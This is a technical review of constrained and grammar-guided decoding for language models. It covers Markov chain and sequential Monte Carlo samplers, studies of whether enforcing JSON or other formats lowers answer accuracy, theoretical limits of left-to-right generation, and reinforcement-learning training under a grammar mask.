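min{1, [P(y) × q(x | y)] / [P(x) × q(y | x)]}

where P is the base probability and q(y | x) is the chance of proposing y from x.

They compared three ways of choosing the cut. "Uniform" picks any position with equal probability. "Priority" picks positions where the base model was uncertain more often. "Restart" always discards the whole text. For Restart, the formula reduces to the product of the new text's unmasked masses divided by the product of the old text's, so it uses the same correction as sequential Monte Carlo weights. In the two-string example, the share of "ba" would fall from 40 per cent to 18 after one step, 11 after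 two and 6.5 after five.

Every text the chain visits is valid, so one can stop at any step. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the distance from the target never increases from one step to the next and approaches zero, provided the method sometimes cuts at the beginning of the text. Without such cuts, the chain could never replace the first token.

On 36 problems in program synthesis and sentence parsing, ten steps of Restart reduced the measured KL divergence by a factor of 5.1 compared with masking. Priority reduced it by a factor of 2.4 and Uniform by 2.1. Keeping part of the old text therefore gave worse results here, perhaps because the most damaging choices came early.

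They also used the sampler for the SQLite test files described at the start. Each method generated 100 files, and a fuzzing program then varied them for an hour to reach as much of SQLite's code as possible. The fuzzer reached 28.3 per cent of the code branches with files from masking, 29.9 per cent with ASAp and 33.7 per cent with ten steps of Priority. With two steps, the result was about the same as for masking. For libxml2, a library that reads XML files, the figures were 10.7, 11.1 and 12.8 per cent for masking, ASAp and ten steps of Priority.

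However, among the three versions of the sampler, those closest to the target distribution produced test files that reached slightly less code. The researchers suggest that Priority produces more variations on the same file, which suits fuzzing. Better sampling helped up to a point, but closeness to the target distribution was a stand-in for the usefulness of the test files, and the two measures rank the methods differently.

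Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, also start from a complete text, but one that may break the rule. Around this draft they build a simplified distribution that treats positions as independent and gives each token its probability given the rest of the draft. This independence lets a logical circuit apply the rule exactly, even when the rule links distant parts of the text. The method draws a valid text near each draft, weights it by comparing its true and simplified probabilities, and resamples. The output always satisfies the rule, but again it follows the target distribution only in the limit of many samples.

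They used this to ban a list of offensive words from the output of Llama 3 8B. After toxic prompts, an automatic classifier flagged at least one continuation in a set as toxic 38 per cent of the time without steering, 32 per cent when a mask banned the words, and 28 per cent with resampling. Perplexity was the same with both methods. The lower toxicity with resampling is consistent with the idea that a mask changes only the last word of an insult, whereas resampling can also replace the words that led up to it.

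The method also solved every Sudoku in a test set, each with ten empty cells. This shows that the circuit enforces the rules, but not that the language model contributes much, since a properly set Sudoku has only one valid solution. The published algorithm also requires a lot of computation, because it scores every text that differs from the draft in one token. For a draft of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,256, that is about 2.6 million texts.

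### Searching for the best text

Before these samplers, researchers mostly treated hard constraints as a search problem. NeuroLogic decoding (2021) searched for a highly probable text that satisfied a logical formula about which words must appear. NeuroLogic A*esque (2022) added look-ahead and is named after A*, a classic search algorithm that ranks partial paths by their length so far plus an estimate of the length remaining. For text, the ranking combines the probability of the prefix with an estimate of how well the rest will turn out.

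That guess plays the role of h or V, but a search is meant to return its best candidate, not to reproduce the proportions of the target distribution. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, so a search has to discard most of them based on its estimate. Search is still used, though. Dang and colleagues mention a 2025 beam search that raises the scores of tokens leading toward an automaton's accepting state.

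*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two aims for reasoning tasks. It uses sequential Monte Carlo with 16 particles and a reward for each partial answer. For mathematics, a reward model scores blocks of 512 tokens. For programs, the blocks are 64 tokens long and the reward comes mainly from running unit tests. The method resamples the particles when their weights become uneven.

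If a duplicated particle has a low reward, the method then rewrites its last block and has the base model continue the original and rewritten versions twice each. It chooses between them with an acceptance rule like the one in the Markov chain sampler, using the rewards of the continuations to estimate the value function. It leaves copies with high rewards unchanged.

The open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B solved 33 per cent of the HumanEval programming tasks on its own. Sequential Monte Carlo with the same reward as the full method, but no look-ahead or rewriting, solved 79 per cent, and the full method solved 88 per cent. The comparison is unfair to the base model, which could not run any tests. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the corresponding figures were 50, 71 and 79 per cent.

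After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the same model scored 74 per cent there. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics, scored 78.5 per cent with this training and 78.2 per cent with steering.

On half of the programming tasks, the full method kept improving with more computation, reaching 94 per cent with about 144,000 tokens per task. Sequential Monte Carlo without look-ahead stayed at about 73 per cent after 16 particles. Drawing many programs and keeping the one with the highest base probability also levelled off at 73 per cent. The paper's experiment does not include the more demanding comparison of choosing among finished programs with the same unit tests.

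The method is closer to a search than to a faithful sampler. Its first stage sharpens each next-token distribution, but its acceptance rule has a different target, the probability of the whole text raised to the fourth power. Rewriting only the low-reward copies also breaks the balance that such rules depend on, because a text can move from a low reward to a high one but not back. This is reasonable if the user wants one correct program, but the convergence guarantee no longer applies to the combined method.

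### Guarantees, costs and failures

| Method | Guarantee | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Monte Carlo with a mask | Target distribution as the number of particles grows | Several texts at once | All particles become copies of one beginning |
| Adaptive weighted rejection sampling | The same, when used for the particles | A few checks per token | Many checks where the model prefers forbidden tokens |
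| Hidden Markov look-ahead | The same, and valid within the token limit | Training once per base model, then 3 to 10 times the latency | A crude forecast skews single texts |
| Markov chain sampler | Always valid, and target distribution as the number of steps grows | Several texts in succession | The chain stays on one text |
| Locally constrained resampling | Always valid, and target distribution as the number of samples grows | Scoring variations of each draft | No draft is near a good valid text |
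| Reward-guided sequential Monte Carlo with rewriting | None for the combination | Trial continuations and reward calls | High-scoring but wrong answers |

Sequential Monte Carlo and the Markov chain can both fail when a mask rarely proposes a text that makes up much of the target distribution. If one particle generates that text, it gets a very large weight, and resampling fills the population with copies of it. If the chain generates it, the chain rejects nearly every replacement and stays there for many steps. Until the text is generated, neither method shows that it is missing, so even weights or a freely moving chain don't prove that the output is close to the target.

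A graphics processor can extend all the particles at the same time. With ten particles, Lipkin and colleagues' filtering method took about three to four times as long as generating a single unsteered text on four of the five tasks. The steps of a chain must run in sequence, but a user who needs 100 test files can run 100 chains in parallel. Particles from one population are less suitable for this, because texts with a common ancestor are not independent samples.

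## Does forcing a format make the answers worse?

A developer who asks a model for JSON usually cares more about whether the answer is right than about the target distribution. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared three arrangements, from strictest to loosest: JSON mode, in which the model's interface enforces valid JSON; asking for a format in the prompt; and letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer. They reported that stricter formats tended to make models perform worse on reasoning tasks, but that converted answers were nearly as accurate as free ones.

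On classification, by contrast, JSON mode made Gemini 1.5 Flash much more accurate on DDXPlus, a medical diagnosis benchmark. Tam and colleagues suggest that it helped by limiting the possible answers.

Kurt soon disputed the claim in *Say What You Mean*, written on behalf of .txt, a company that makes software for structured generation and so has an interest in the outcome. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, later found mistakes in the original prompts. The prompt for one task listed seven options but told the model to choose from "four", and some of its worked examples did not match the task.

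Such mistakes weaken individual results, but the comparison also has a more basic problem. When a developer both asks for JSON and enforces it, the request changes the prompt and the enforcement changes the next-token probabilities, so either could be the cause if accuracy falls.

### Separating the request from the mask

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the two effects separately. They define the format tax as a model's performance when it answers freely minus its performance when it must use a format. They tested six open-weight and four closed models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The tasks were 500 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions, 500 logic puzzles and 500 writing assignments.

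The models answered each question freely, then with a prompt that requested a format, and then with the same prompt and a mask. The researchers counted a right answer even if a parser would have rejected the output, so a lower score means worse answers and not just formatting errors. Their first scoring program missed right answers surrounded by markup and measured a drop in score of 10.1 percentage points on the mathematics problems. When a language model did the scoring instead, the drop was 6.6 points.

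On the open-weight models, requesting a format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and the mask lowered them by a further 1.6. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect. The effect appeared with the prompt alone in 36 of these and required the mask in the other three. D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick had helped to develop both ASAp and the Markov chain sampler, which correct the mask's distortion, so this result limits how much their own earlier methods can improve answers.

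The average hides large differences, however. These are some of the most extreme results on the mathematics problems, as changes in percentage points from free answers:

| Model and format | Request alone | Request and mask |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B, JSON | −11.9 | −22.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, JSON | −9.1 | −15.6 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, XML | −4.1 | −12.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, XML | −14.2 | −2.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, LaTeX | −24.7 | −4.2 |

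The mask nearly doubled SmolLM3's loss but removed most of Nemotron's. The average effect is small partly because opposite effects like these cancel out, so a developer cannot assume that a mask will lower a particular model's score by only a point or two.

Asking for a format may make answers worse by changing how much the model writes. Formatted answers were shorter than free-form ones 71 per cent of the time, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Where the length changed most, in either direction, more than 40 per cent of the answers that had been right became wrong.

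Overall, 24 per cent of right answers became wrong without a mask and 26 per cent with one. These figures overstate the damage. Losing 24 per cent of the right answers alone would have lowered accuracy by about 15 points, but accuracy fell by only about 4, so many wrong answers must have become right. The researchers also drew only one answer per question at a temperature of 1, so some answers would have changed even with an identical prompt.

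Adding the grammar or worked examples to the prompt did not close the gap. Forcing a format also made writing worse. A language model acting as judge gave essays by Qwen3-8B 51.5 per cent when Qwen3-8B wrote freely and 13.7 points less when it wrote in LaTeX. After the researchers stripped out the markup, the LaTeX essays still scored 10.1 points lower than the freely written ones, so most of the loss was in the prose.

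Three of the four closed models showed almost no format tax. When the prompt requested a format, the average accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano rose by 1 to 3 points. Most of the larger gains came on logic puzzles, where a template with a field for reasoning seems to have helped the models work through the clues. The fourth, the older GPT-5 nano, lost 5.2 points. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether special training explains the newer models' results, because the developers don't publish their training details.

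The exception was GPT-5.4 nano under enforced formats other than JSON. Enforcement clearly caused the loss, because requesting XML lowered the model's mathematics score by only 2.7 points, while enforcing it lowered the score by 59.4. Requesting LaTeX lowered the score by 2.3 points and enforcing it by 28.7. The model often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" and did no calculation. On the same XML prompt, GPT-5 nano scored 87 per cent and GPT-5.4 nano scored 30 per cent. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had trained the newer model to work with enforced JSON and that this training did not carry over to other grammars.

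### A proof that masking cannot lower accuracy

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in a preprint of October 2026, *Constrained Decoding* (2026). They argue that masking never harms a model's accuracy if the prompt and the expected format stay the same. Their proof concerns the final answer, after the model has finished reasoning:

1. Fix the prompt and the reasoning, and suppose that exactly one token sequence y* counts as the right answer.
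2. Without a mask, the expected accuracy is P(y*), the probability that the model writes this sequence.
3. If y* is valid, masking divides its probability by the product of the unmasked masses along the way, m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ.
4. Each mass is at most 1, so the division cannot lower the probability of y*. If the mask removes any token to which the model gave some probability along this path, the probability of y* rises.

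Whether a mask improves accuracy can depend on what counts as a right answer. Suppose the right answer is 42. After its reasoning, the model writes 42 in valid JSON with probability 0.5, 41 in valid JSON with probability 0.1, and the sentence "The answer is 42" with probability 0.4. The mask rules out the sentence, so the probability of 42 in valid JSON rises to 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. The mask therefore raises accuracy from 50 to 83 per cent if only valid JSON counts, but lowers it from 90 to 83 per cent if the sentence counts too.

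Nguyen and colleagues count all unparseable answers as wrong, while Lee and colleagues count them as correct if their content is right. The two papers can therefore report opposite effects of a mask without contradicting each other.

The proof also assumes that the mask permits the right answer. In one test, models had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, but the mask allowed only substitutes such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell from 94.6 to 85.8 per cent. The assumption also fails in ordinary use, as with the type-checking engine that rejected 23 per cent of valid TypeScript programs.

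If the mask also restricts the reasoning, the paper calls the effect "indeterminate", because a constraint may exclude good reasoning as well as bad. However, the argument extends to this case if only valid outputs count as right. Masking never lowers the probability of a valid text, so it can't lower the total probability of the valid texts that reason inside a JSON field and reach the right answer.

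The researchers used greedy decoding in most of their experiments. With greedy decoding, a mask doesn't change an output that would have been valid without it, because the mask permits every token in that output. So when a mask covers the whole output, the experiments could measure how much it helps under this scoring rule, but they could hardly have found that it hurts.

Ten open-weight models solved the tasks, and an eleventh extracted answers in some of the tests. The largest gains came where the unmasked output was unusable. When Gemma 2 9B had to reason inside a JSON object, its score on a set of school mathematics problems was 0 per cent without a mask and 87 per cent with one. Only 0.2 per cent of its unmasked outputs could be parsed.

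Models often explained their reasoning before giving the JSON or wrapped the JSON in a Markdown code block, and both counted as failures. A developer whose program can extract JSON from such text would have seen a smaller gain.

When the models reasoned in ordinary text and gave only the answer in JSON, enforcing the format made little difference. On a task that required joining the last letters of four names, it raised accuracy by at most 1.2 points for nine of the ten models. Adding a rule that the answer must have exactly four letters raised accuracy by up to 17.4 points. For the names Camilo, Becky, Eliza and Rebecca, one model correctly listed o, y, a and a but then answered "oya". With the length rule, it answered "oyaa". This gain comes from the information the rule gives the decoder about the answer, not from the format.

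These experiments can't show whether masking harms reasoning inside JSON. On a harder version of the task with eight names, Llama 3 8B scored 2 per cent with a mask on the whole JSON object and 29 per cent when it reasoned freely before giving a masked answer. Without a mask, none of its JSON outputs could be parsed, so it scored zero regardless of whether its answers were right. Either the request for JSON or the mask could therefore have harmed the reasoning in the run that scored 2 per cent.

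### When a model has little capacity to spare

Forcing a format might worsen small models' answers more, since producing the format takes up a larger part of what they can do. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested this with three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Each model answered 1,000 simple problems under several conditions, including one where the prompt asked for JSON and another where a mask permitted only a short JSON object containing the answer.

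| Share of outputs (%) | Prompt only | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON object | 61.5 | 100.0 |
| Right answer in any form | 19.7 | 11.0 |
| Right answer in a valid object | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Valid object with a wrong answer | 49.5 | 88.9 |

Here too, the result depends on the scoring rule. The mask lowered the score by 8.7 points when every right answer counted, but by only 1 point when the answer also had to be in a valid object.

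On two-step arithmetic, the models got 32 per cent of the answers right without a mask, although only a third of the outputs were valid. With the mask, they got 5 per cent right, probably because it blocked the text in which they had been working out the sums. One model, SmolLM2, improved with the mask, from about 13 to 19 per cent. The accuracy of a three-billion-parameter model fell from 39 to 24 per cent.

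Wrong answers in valid JSON are a particular problem because software can detect broken JSON and try again, but it will act on a valid object. Ray demonstrates this with 200 requests to schedule a meeting. Qwen2.5-1.5B produced valid JSON every time, both with and without a mask, but the details were right 91.5 per cent of the time without the mask and 48 per cent with it. All 104 faulty objects produced with the mask had the wrong duration. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting resulted in a 180-minute booking.

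The mask as described can't have caused this drop, because masking can't shift more probability than the model gives to invalid outputs. All 200 outputs were valid, so that share is very probably below 1.5 per cent.

Something else must have differed between the two conditions. The engine may have enforced a narrower format than the validator accepted, for instance by fixing the order of the fields. The instructions may also have differed, since the prompt Ray prints doesn't list the required fields, yet the model supplied all of them every time. SmolLM2's accuracy in the main test varied between the servers vLLM and SGLang, so Ray treats the tax as a property of the whole system, including the server, not just the model.

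Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, studied the request without any grammar-constrained decoding. The main comparison used 100 hard competition problems and three prompts. One briefly asked the model to think step by step. Another required a detailed JSON object, with fields for the known values, the approach and each step. The third asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose, to separate the effect of JSON from that of a longer prompt. The table gives average accuracy over three runs, in per cent:

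| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

On easy school problems, JSON changed accuracy by at most 4 points. Fan concludes that a format does harm when the task leaves a model little spare capacity. Sonnet and Haiku were about equally accurate with the short prompt, but on the problems they both solved, Sonnet needed a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665.

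For Haiku, most of the loss came from the token limit. At 2,048 tokens, 49 per cent of its JSON answers were cut off. Raising the limit to 8,192 reduced the loss from 36.2 to 4.7 points. Lee and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens, which may explain why they found no loss for the same model. GPT-4o mini never reached the limit, and raising it improved the model's JSON score only from 34 to 36 per cent, so its loss has some other cause.

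Leaving out the reasoning also lowered scores, and did far more harm than the JSON syntax itself. With one field for reasoning and one for the answer, Haiku scored 90 per cent and GPT-4o scored 59 per cent. GPT-4o scored only 17 per cent when the JSON object had just an answer field.

The evidence about stronger models is less reliable. When Fan later repeated Sonnet's test with the detailed JSON prompt, its accuracy was 60 and 63 per cent, compared with 93 per cent in the original batch. Fan attributes this to a change in the provider's service, but the claim that JSON does not harm Sonnet on hard problems depends on results from this same prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96.2 per cent of 133 competition problems with the short prompt and 91.0 per cent with JSON. It solved ten problems only with the short prompt and three only with JSON, a difference that could be due to chance. Fan also cites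 an analysis by Yuan and colleagues (2026) that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

A model can use the tokens it writes as working space, so requiring an immediate answer limits what it can compute. Lee and colleagues cite a proof by Banerjee and colleagues (2025) that if the grammar permits only finitely many outputs and no reasoning, a model can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are roughly the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can handle. The remedies therefore let the model reason first and apply the format later.

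One option is to call the model twice, first to answer in any form and then to put that answer in the required format. In Lee and colleagues' tests on open-weight models, this raised accuracy by 6.8 points on average over answering directly in the format. It significantly improved 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened two, but used roughly twice as many tokens. Letting the model write hidden reasoning before its visible answer raised accuracy by 9.2 points, improving 43 combinations and worsening 11. On writing tasks, the second call recovered only part of the lost quality, and hidden reasoning did not reliably help.

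A prompt can also ask a model to reason first and then format its answer within a single response. With such a prompt, Haiku recovered 80 per cent of the accuracy it had lost to Fan's detailed JSON format, and GPT-4o mini recovered 87 per cent. In a smaller test by Ray, four small models got 41 per cent of answers right when they reasoned before the formatting step, 37 per cent when the schema included a reasoning field, and 27 per cent when it had only an answer field.

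In Draft-Conditioned Constrained Decoding (Reddy et al., 2026), the model first writes a draft without constraints. It then generates the formatted answer with the draft as part of its input, under a mask that guarantees valid output. The draft should also reduce the mask's distortion, because once it contains the answer, the model mainly has to copy that answer into the format and so puts more of its probability on valid tokens.

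Some of Lee and colleagues' two-call tests also paired a free answer with a masked second call. When Qwen3-32B answered directly in JSON under a mask, it lost 7 to 13 points on the three reasoning tasks. When it answered freely first, its masked JSON was about 1 point more accurate than its free answers.

CRANE, a system by Banerjee and colleagues (2025), lets the model write freely until it produces an opening delimiter, then applies the mask until the closing one. *Thinking Before Constraining* describes two weaknesses of this method. First, the mask also restricts any intermediate formulas between delimiters, so the model cannot use a rounding function in its reasoning if the grammar lacks one. Second, only the prompt encourages the model to put its final answer between delimiters, so the model may leave them out, and a program may then fail to find the answer.

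In-Writing, the method proposed in that paper, uses a trigger token instead:

1. The model reasons without a mask.
2. When it produces the marker that would normally end the text, the decoder holds back the marker and turns on the mask.
3. The model writes a short JSON object containing the answer, which typically adds 5 to 20 tokens.

An earlier version also started the mask at `{`. This character can occur in the middle of a calculation, so the mask sometimes started too soon, and accuracy on school mathematics was more than 30 per cent lower than with the end marker alone.

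The developers tested In-Writing on several tasks. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, in per cent:

| Task | Free text | Mask from the start | Free text, then a second model | In-Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 66.2 | 48.9 | 74.7 | 77.9 |
| Joining last letters | 41.9 | 28.0 | 70.1 | 70.3 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 1.0 | 15.7 | 27.0 | 39.2 |

All the methods except the one that applied the mask from the start used the same reasoning and differed only in how they extracted the answer. The free-text method looked for a phrase such as "answer is:" and missed answers that were worded differently. The gain over free text therefore comes from better extraction.

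In-Writing scored 24 to 42 points higher than masking from the start, but the comparison favours In-Writing. The prompts asked for an answer in ordinary text, while the mask forced the model to write JSON from the start. Lee and colleagues left out this combination of prompt and mask because it produced incoherent text.

In-Writing's developers report gains of up to 32 per cent over CRANE on mathematical problems with symbols in place of numbers. They checked In-Writing's answers by hand because some of the reference solutions were faulty, but took the results for the other methods from the CRANE paper. Some of the difference may therefore come from the scoring.

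### How much of the loss comes from the mask?

Only some of these studies changed the mask while keeping the prompt the same, and they did not all count the same answers as right.

| Study | What it compared | What one can attribute to the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Tam and colleagues | JSON mode, requested formats and free answers | Nothing separately, because prompt and enforcement changed together |
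| Lee and colleagues | The same prompt with and without a mask, counting every right answer | An average loss of 1.6 points on open-weight models, with large effects in both directions, and GPT-5.4 nano's collapse outside JSON |
| *Constrained Decoding* | The same prompt with and without a mask, counting only parseable answers | More usable answers, but no conclusion about the quality of reasoning inside JSON |
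| Ray | A requested format and an enforced one | Valid output, but not the calendar errors |
| Fan | Different prompts and interface settings, without grammar-constrained decoding | Nothing |

None of them compared masking with the target distribution. Lee and colleagues argue that the small average gap between masked and unmasked accuracy limits how much accuracy a better sampler could recover. But the unmasked outputs include invalid texts, which the target distribution excludes. Without a mask, 56 per cent of the outputs in their tests were valid and 57 per cent of the answers were right. That total could arise, for example, if about 65 per cent of the valid outputs and 48 per cent of the invalid ones were right. In that case, if every question had the same share of valid outputs, a perfect sampler would reach about 65 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the unmasked model.

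The gap could also be reversed, if models answer more accurately when they ignore the format. Rejection sampling on the same questions would settle this, since it samples exactly from the target distribution and more than half of the attempts would succeed on average. The closest evidence is from Loula and colleagues' sequential Monte Carlo experiments, where correcting the mask's distortion produced modest gains at best.

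## How far ahead does the model itself look, and can it be trained to look further?

A language model's next-token probabilities depend on the probabilities of whole texts. By the chain rule, the probability of a next token is the total probability of all finished texts that begin with the prefix and that token, divided by the total for all finished texts that begin with the prefix. In the toy case, "Sure" has a probability of 0.6 because "Sure thing" and "Sure sir" have 0.30 each. People often call language models greedy because they write one token at a time, but greedy decoding is only one way of using these probabilities.

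To predict the next word well, a model needs some forecast of the words after it. After "For breakfast she boiled", the right probability for "an" depends on how likely "egg" is to follow.

The short-sightedness comes from how we use the model's next-token probabilities. If we always take the most likely token, we can miss the most likely text. If we mask tokens to impose an outside requirement, we apply it one step at a time to probabilities that the model computed without it. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) points out that in both cases the right choice can be hard to calculate, even where each next-token probability is easy to compute.

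### Learning foresight from next tokens

During training, the model predicts each token of a real text from the real tokens before it, a procedure called teacher forcing. This seems to reward only the next guess. Blondel and colleagues show why it can still teach foresight by comparing such a model with an energy-based model, which scores complete texts and gives each one a probability proportional to exp(score). Suppose the score of a text is a sum of contributions r, one for each token. A model that writes from left to right has the same distribution if it scores each next token v, other than the end marker, as

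r(prefix, v) + F(prefix + v)

where F is the logarithm of the total weight of all continuations. Like the value function, F is too costly to compute directly, but training on examples avoids this calculation. Blondel and colleagues prove that if the models could represent any function, the best next-token predictor would fit the data exactly as well as the best whole-text model, so its scores would already include F.

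They checked this with tiny models, for which they could compute every probability. A transformer given only the prefix reached the same minimum loss as one given the whole text, and the two improved at almost the same rate throughout training.

The proof does not account for the limits of real networks or the difficulty of training them. A left-to-right model has to compute F from the prefix alone, whereas a whole-text model only has to score the text it receives. Blondel and colleagues also show that if every next-token score is within ε of the correct one, the KL divergence between the two distributions is at most 2Tε, where T is the maximum length. With 500 tokens and an error of 0.01, the bound is 10 nats, or about 14 bits, which is far too weak to guarantee that the distributions are similar.

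### Futures that are too hard to predict

Some texts that a program can generate quickly are hard to generate from left to right. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) uses texts that give a number and then its two prime factors. A program can choose two large primes first and then multiply them. A language model that starts with the product can't store primes chosen beforehand, because its next-token probabilities depend only on the text so far. It would have to factor the number it has just written, and no one knows an efficient way to do that for large numbers. For long enough texts, the total variation distance between any ordinary language model's output and the correct distribution is at least 0.99.

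Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, prove a related result with logical formulas. Each text consists of a formula followed by a list of true and false values that satisfies it, and all the lists for a given formula are equally likely. Checking such a text is easy. But take any formula φ with n variables and build the longer formula "A is false, or φ holds", with A as the first variable in the list. If A is false, the other variables can have any values, which gives 2ⁿ lists. If A is true, the other values must satisfy φ. If s lists do, the correct probability that the first value is "true" is

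s / (s + 2ⁿ)

This is above zero only if φ has a solution. Deciding whether it does is an NP-complete problem, one of a class whose solutions are easy to check but, most computer scientists believe, hard to find. To give this single token the right probability, a model would have to solve that problem.

Lin and colleagues show that even approximating such probabilities to within a constant factor is hard, under a standard assumption about NP-complete problems. More training data doesn't help, and a larger model helps only if its size or running time grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. These results concern the worst case as texts get longer, so they don't rule out a model that handles every formula of a practical size. Lin and colleagues also leave open how common such distributions are.

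The same difficulty limits what retraining can achieve. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, unless P = NP, for some efficient base model and some efficient yes/no test, no efficient left-to-right model can produce exactly the texts that pass. In such a case, no practical model can learn to sample from the target distribution token by token, even though we can write that distribution down.

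Other kinds of model avoid this limit, but each has a drawback. An energy-based model can assign the right scores to whole texts, but sampling from it is slow. A model that looks up stored answers needs an impractically large store. A model can also write hidden text before the visible text. In the factoring example, it could first write the two primes as hidden text and then multiply them. However, computing the probability of a visible text then requires summing over all the hidden texts that could have led to it.

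Lin and colleagues also prove that hidden text gives the model no additional power if it comes after the visible text. This agrees with the experiments on formats, where models did better when they reasoned before giving a formatted answer.

They also tried a milder change, multiplying a trained model's probability for each text by a learned weight for the whole text. The product has the same form as the reward-weighted target distribution. This change slightly improved perplexity for two types of network on each of three text collections, which suggests that ordinary next-token training had missed some properties of whole texts.

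### Evidence of planning

Experiments can test how far ahead ordinary models plan. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that one of their models had internal representations of possible rhyme words before it began a line of verse, and that altering these representations changed the line it wrote. This is stronger evidence of planning than a good couplet alone, because a model could also find a rhyme by luck at the end of the line.

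*Your LLM Knows the Future* reports that fine-tuning existing models to produce several future tokens at once made them nearly five times as fast on code and mathematics, and almost two and a half times as fast on general chat, with no loss of quality. This is only indirect evidence that the models already contained information about later tokens, since fine-tuning may have added it and the next few tokens of code are often easy to guess.

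Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argued the opposite, that next-token training itself causes failures in planning. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model has to write a route through a maze where five corridors leave the entrance and only one leads to the exit. Choosing the first turn requires looking ahead to the exit, but every later step only requires following the corridor. Under teacher forcing, the model receives the correct first turn before it predicts the second step, so it can predict almost every token correctly by learning to follow corridors. When it later writes a route by itself, it guesses the first turn, and about four times out of five it picks a wrong corridor and follows it.

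Blondel and colleagues reply that the best possible next-token predictor does look ahead, so the failure must come from training that doesn't reach that optimum. In the maze, choosing the right first turn would also improve a model's score under teacher forcing, but only on one token of the route. They cite Frydenlund (2024), which attributes the planning failures to misleading correlations that models learn when the training signal is weak. The two positions are compatible, since a training objective can reward foresight without making it easy to learn. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) also cites Bachmann and Nagarajan's finding that some tokens are much harder to learn than others.

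Several researchers have changed the model or its training to help it look ahead. In *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023), the network processes possible continuations before it predicts the next token. It outperformed ordinary transformers that had more parameters on several tasks, but on some of them the benefit may have come from the extra computation rather than from the content of the continuations. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues train a model to look ahead internally, because ordinary generation fixes one token at every step and uses the same amount of computation for easy and hard tokens.

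In *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) train the model on texts it has generated itself, so that it also learns from its own earlier errors. Their method brings the statistics of these texts closer to those of real continuations. They report that it matched the accuracy of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, although it needs no reward or checker. These methods aim at better text in general, but if we know the requirement in advance, we can also train for it directly.

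### Training with the mask on

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model to a particular grammar. One task is translating English into glosses, which are written labels for the signs of a sign language. In one example, greedy decoding under a mask starts with THE, which has a probability of 0.82. But the grammar allows only complete glosses, so the model has to continue to THEREFORE-DESC, through tokens to which it gives almost no probability. Beam search avoids this gloss but replaces three content words with the generic gloss X. The base model gives this output almost the same average log-probability per token as the correct answer, so probability alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

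GrammarRL therefore rewards an output y for input x in two ways. The direct reward is the average log-probability of y's tokens given x. The reverse reward is the average log-probability of x's tokens given y, which is low if the output has lost information about the input. The total is

r(x, y) = (1 − λ) × direct / σ₁ + λ × reverse / σ₂

where σ₁ and σ₂ are constants that put the two rewards on similar scales, and λ is normally one half. Neither reward requires a correct answer written by a person. Training repeats these steps:

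1. With the mask on, sample three outputs for an input and add the best one that beam search finds.
2. Have a frozen copy of the base model compute both rewards for each output, without the mask.
3. Subtract the average reward of the other three outputs from each output's reward.
4. Adjust the model to make outputs with a positive difference more likely and those with a negative difference less likely, with a penalty for moving away from the frozen copy.

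If the four rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 6, for example, the last output has a difference of 4. Leaving the mask off in the second step matters because, with it on, forced tokens would have a probability of 1 and the reward could not penalize a trap like THEREFORE-DESC.

The researchers trained Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters to produce glosses, classify scientific abstracts, and find the names of people, places and organisations. The table gives scores out of 100 for the smallest and largest models. Glosses are scored with BLEU and the other tasks with F1, which penalises both missed and wrong labels.

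| Task and model size | Mask, greedy | Mask, beam search | GrammarRL, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glosses, 1 billion | 34.2 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| Glosses, 8 billion | 61.1 | 63.2 | 75.4 |
| Abstracts, 1 billion | 38.4 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| Abstracts, 8 billion | 47.8 | 51.2 | 56.0 |
| Names, 1 billion | 43.5 | 59.0 | 57.8 |
| Names, 8 billion | 75.2 | 85.7 | 78.7 |

Across all nine combinations of task and model, GrammarRL beat greedy decoding with a mask by 9.8 points on average. On names, beam search with the untrained model beat GrammarRL, by 7 points for the largest model. The researchers trained each version only once, so their error estimates cover differences between test sets but not between training runs. The gloss collection comes from automatic conversion of English text, so the scores don't measure how useful the glosses would be to people who sign.

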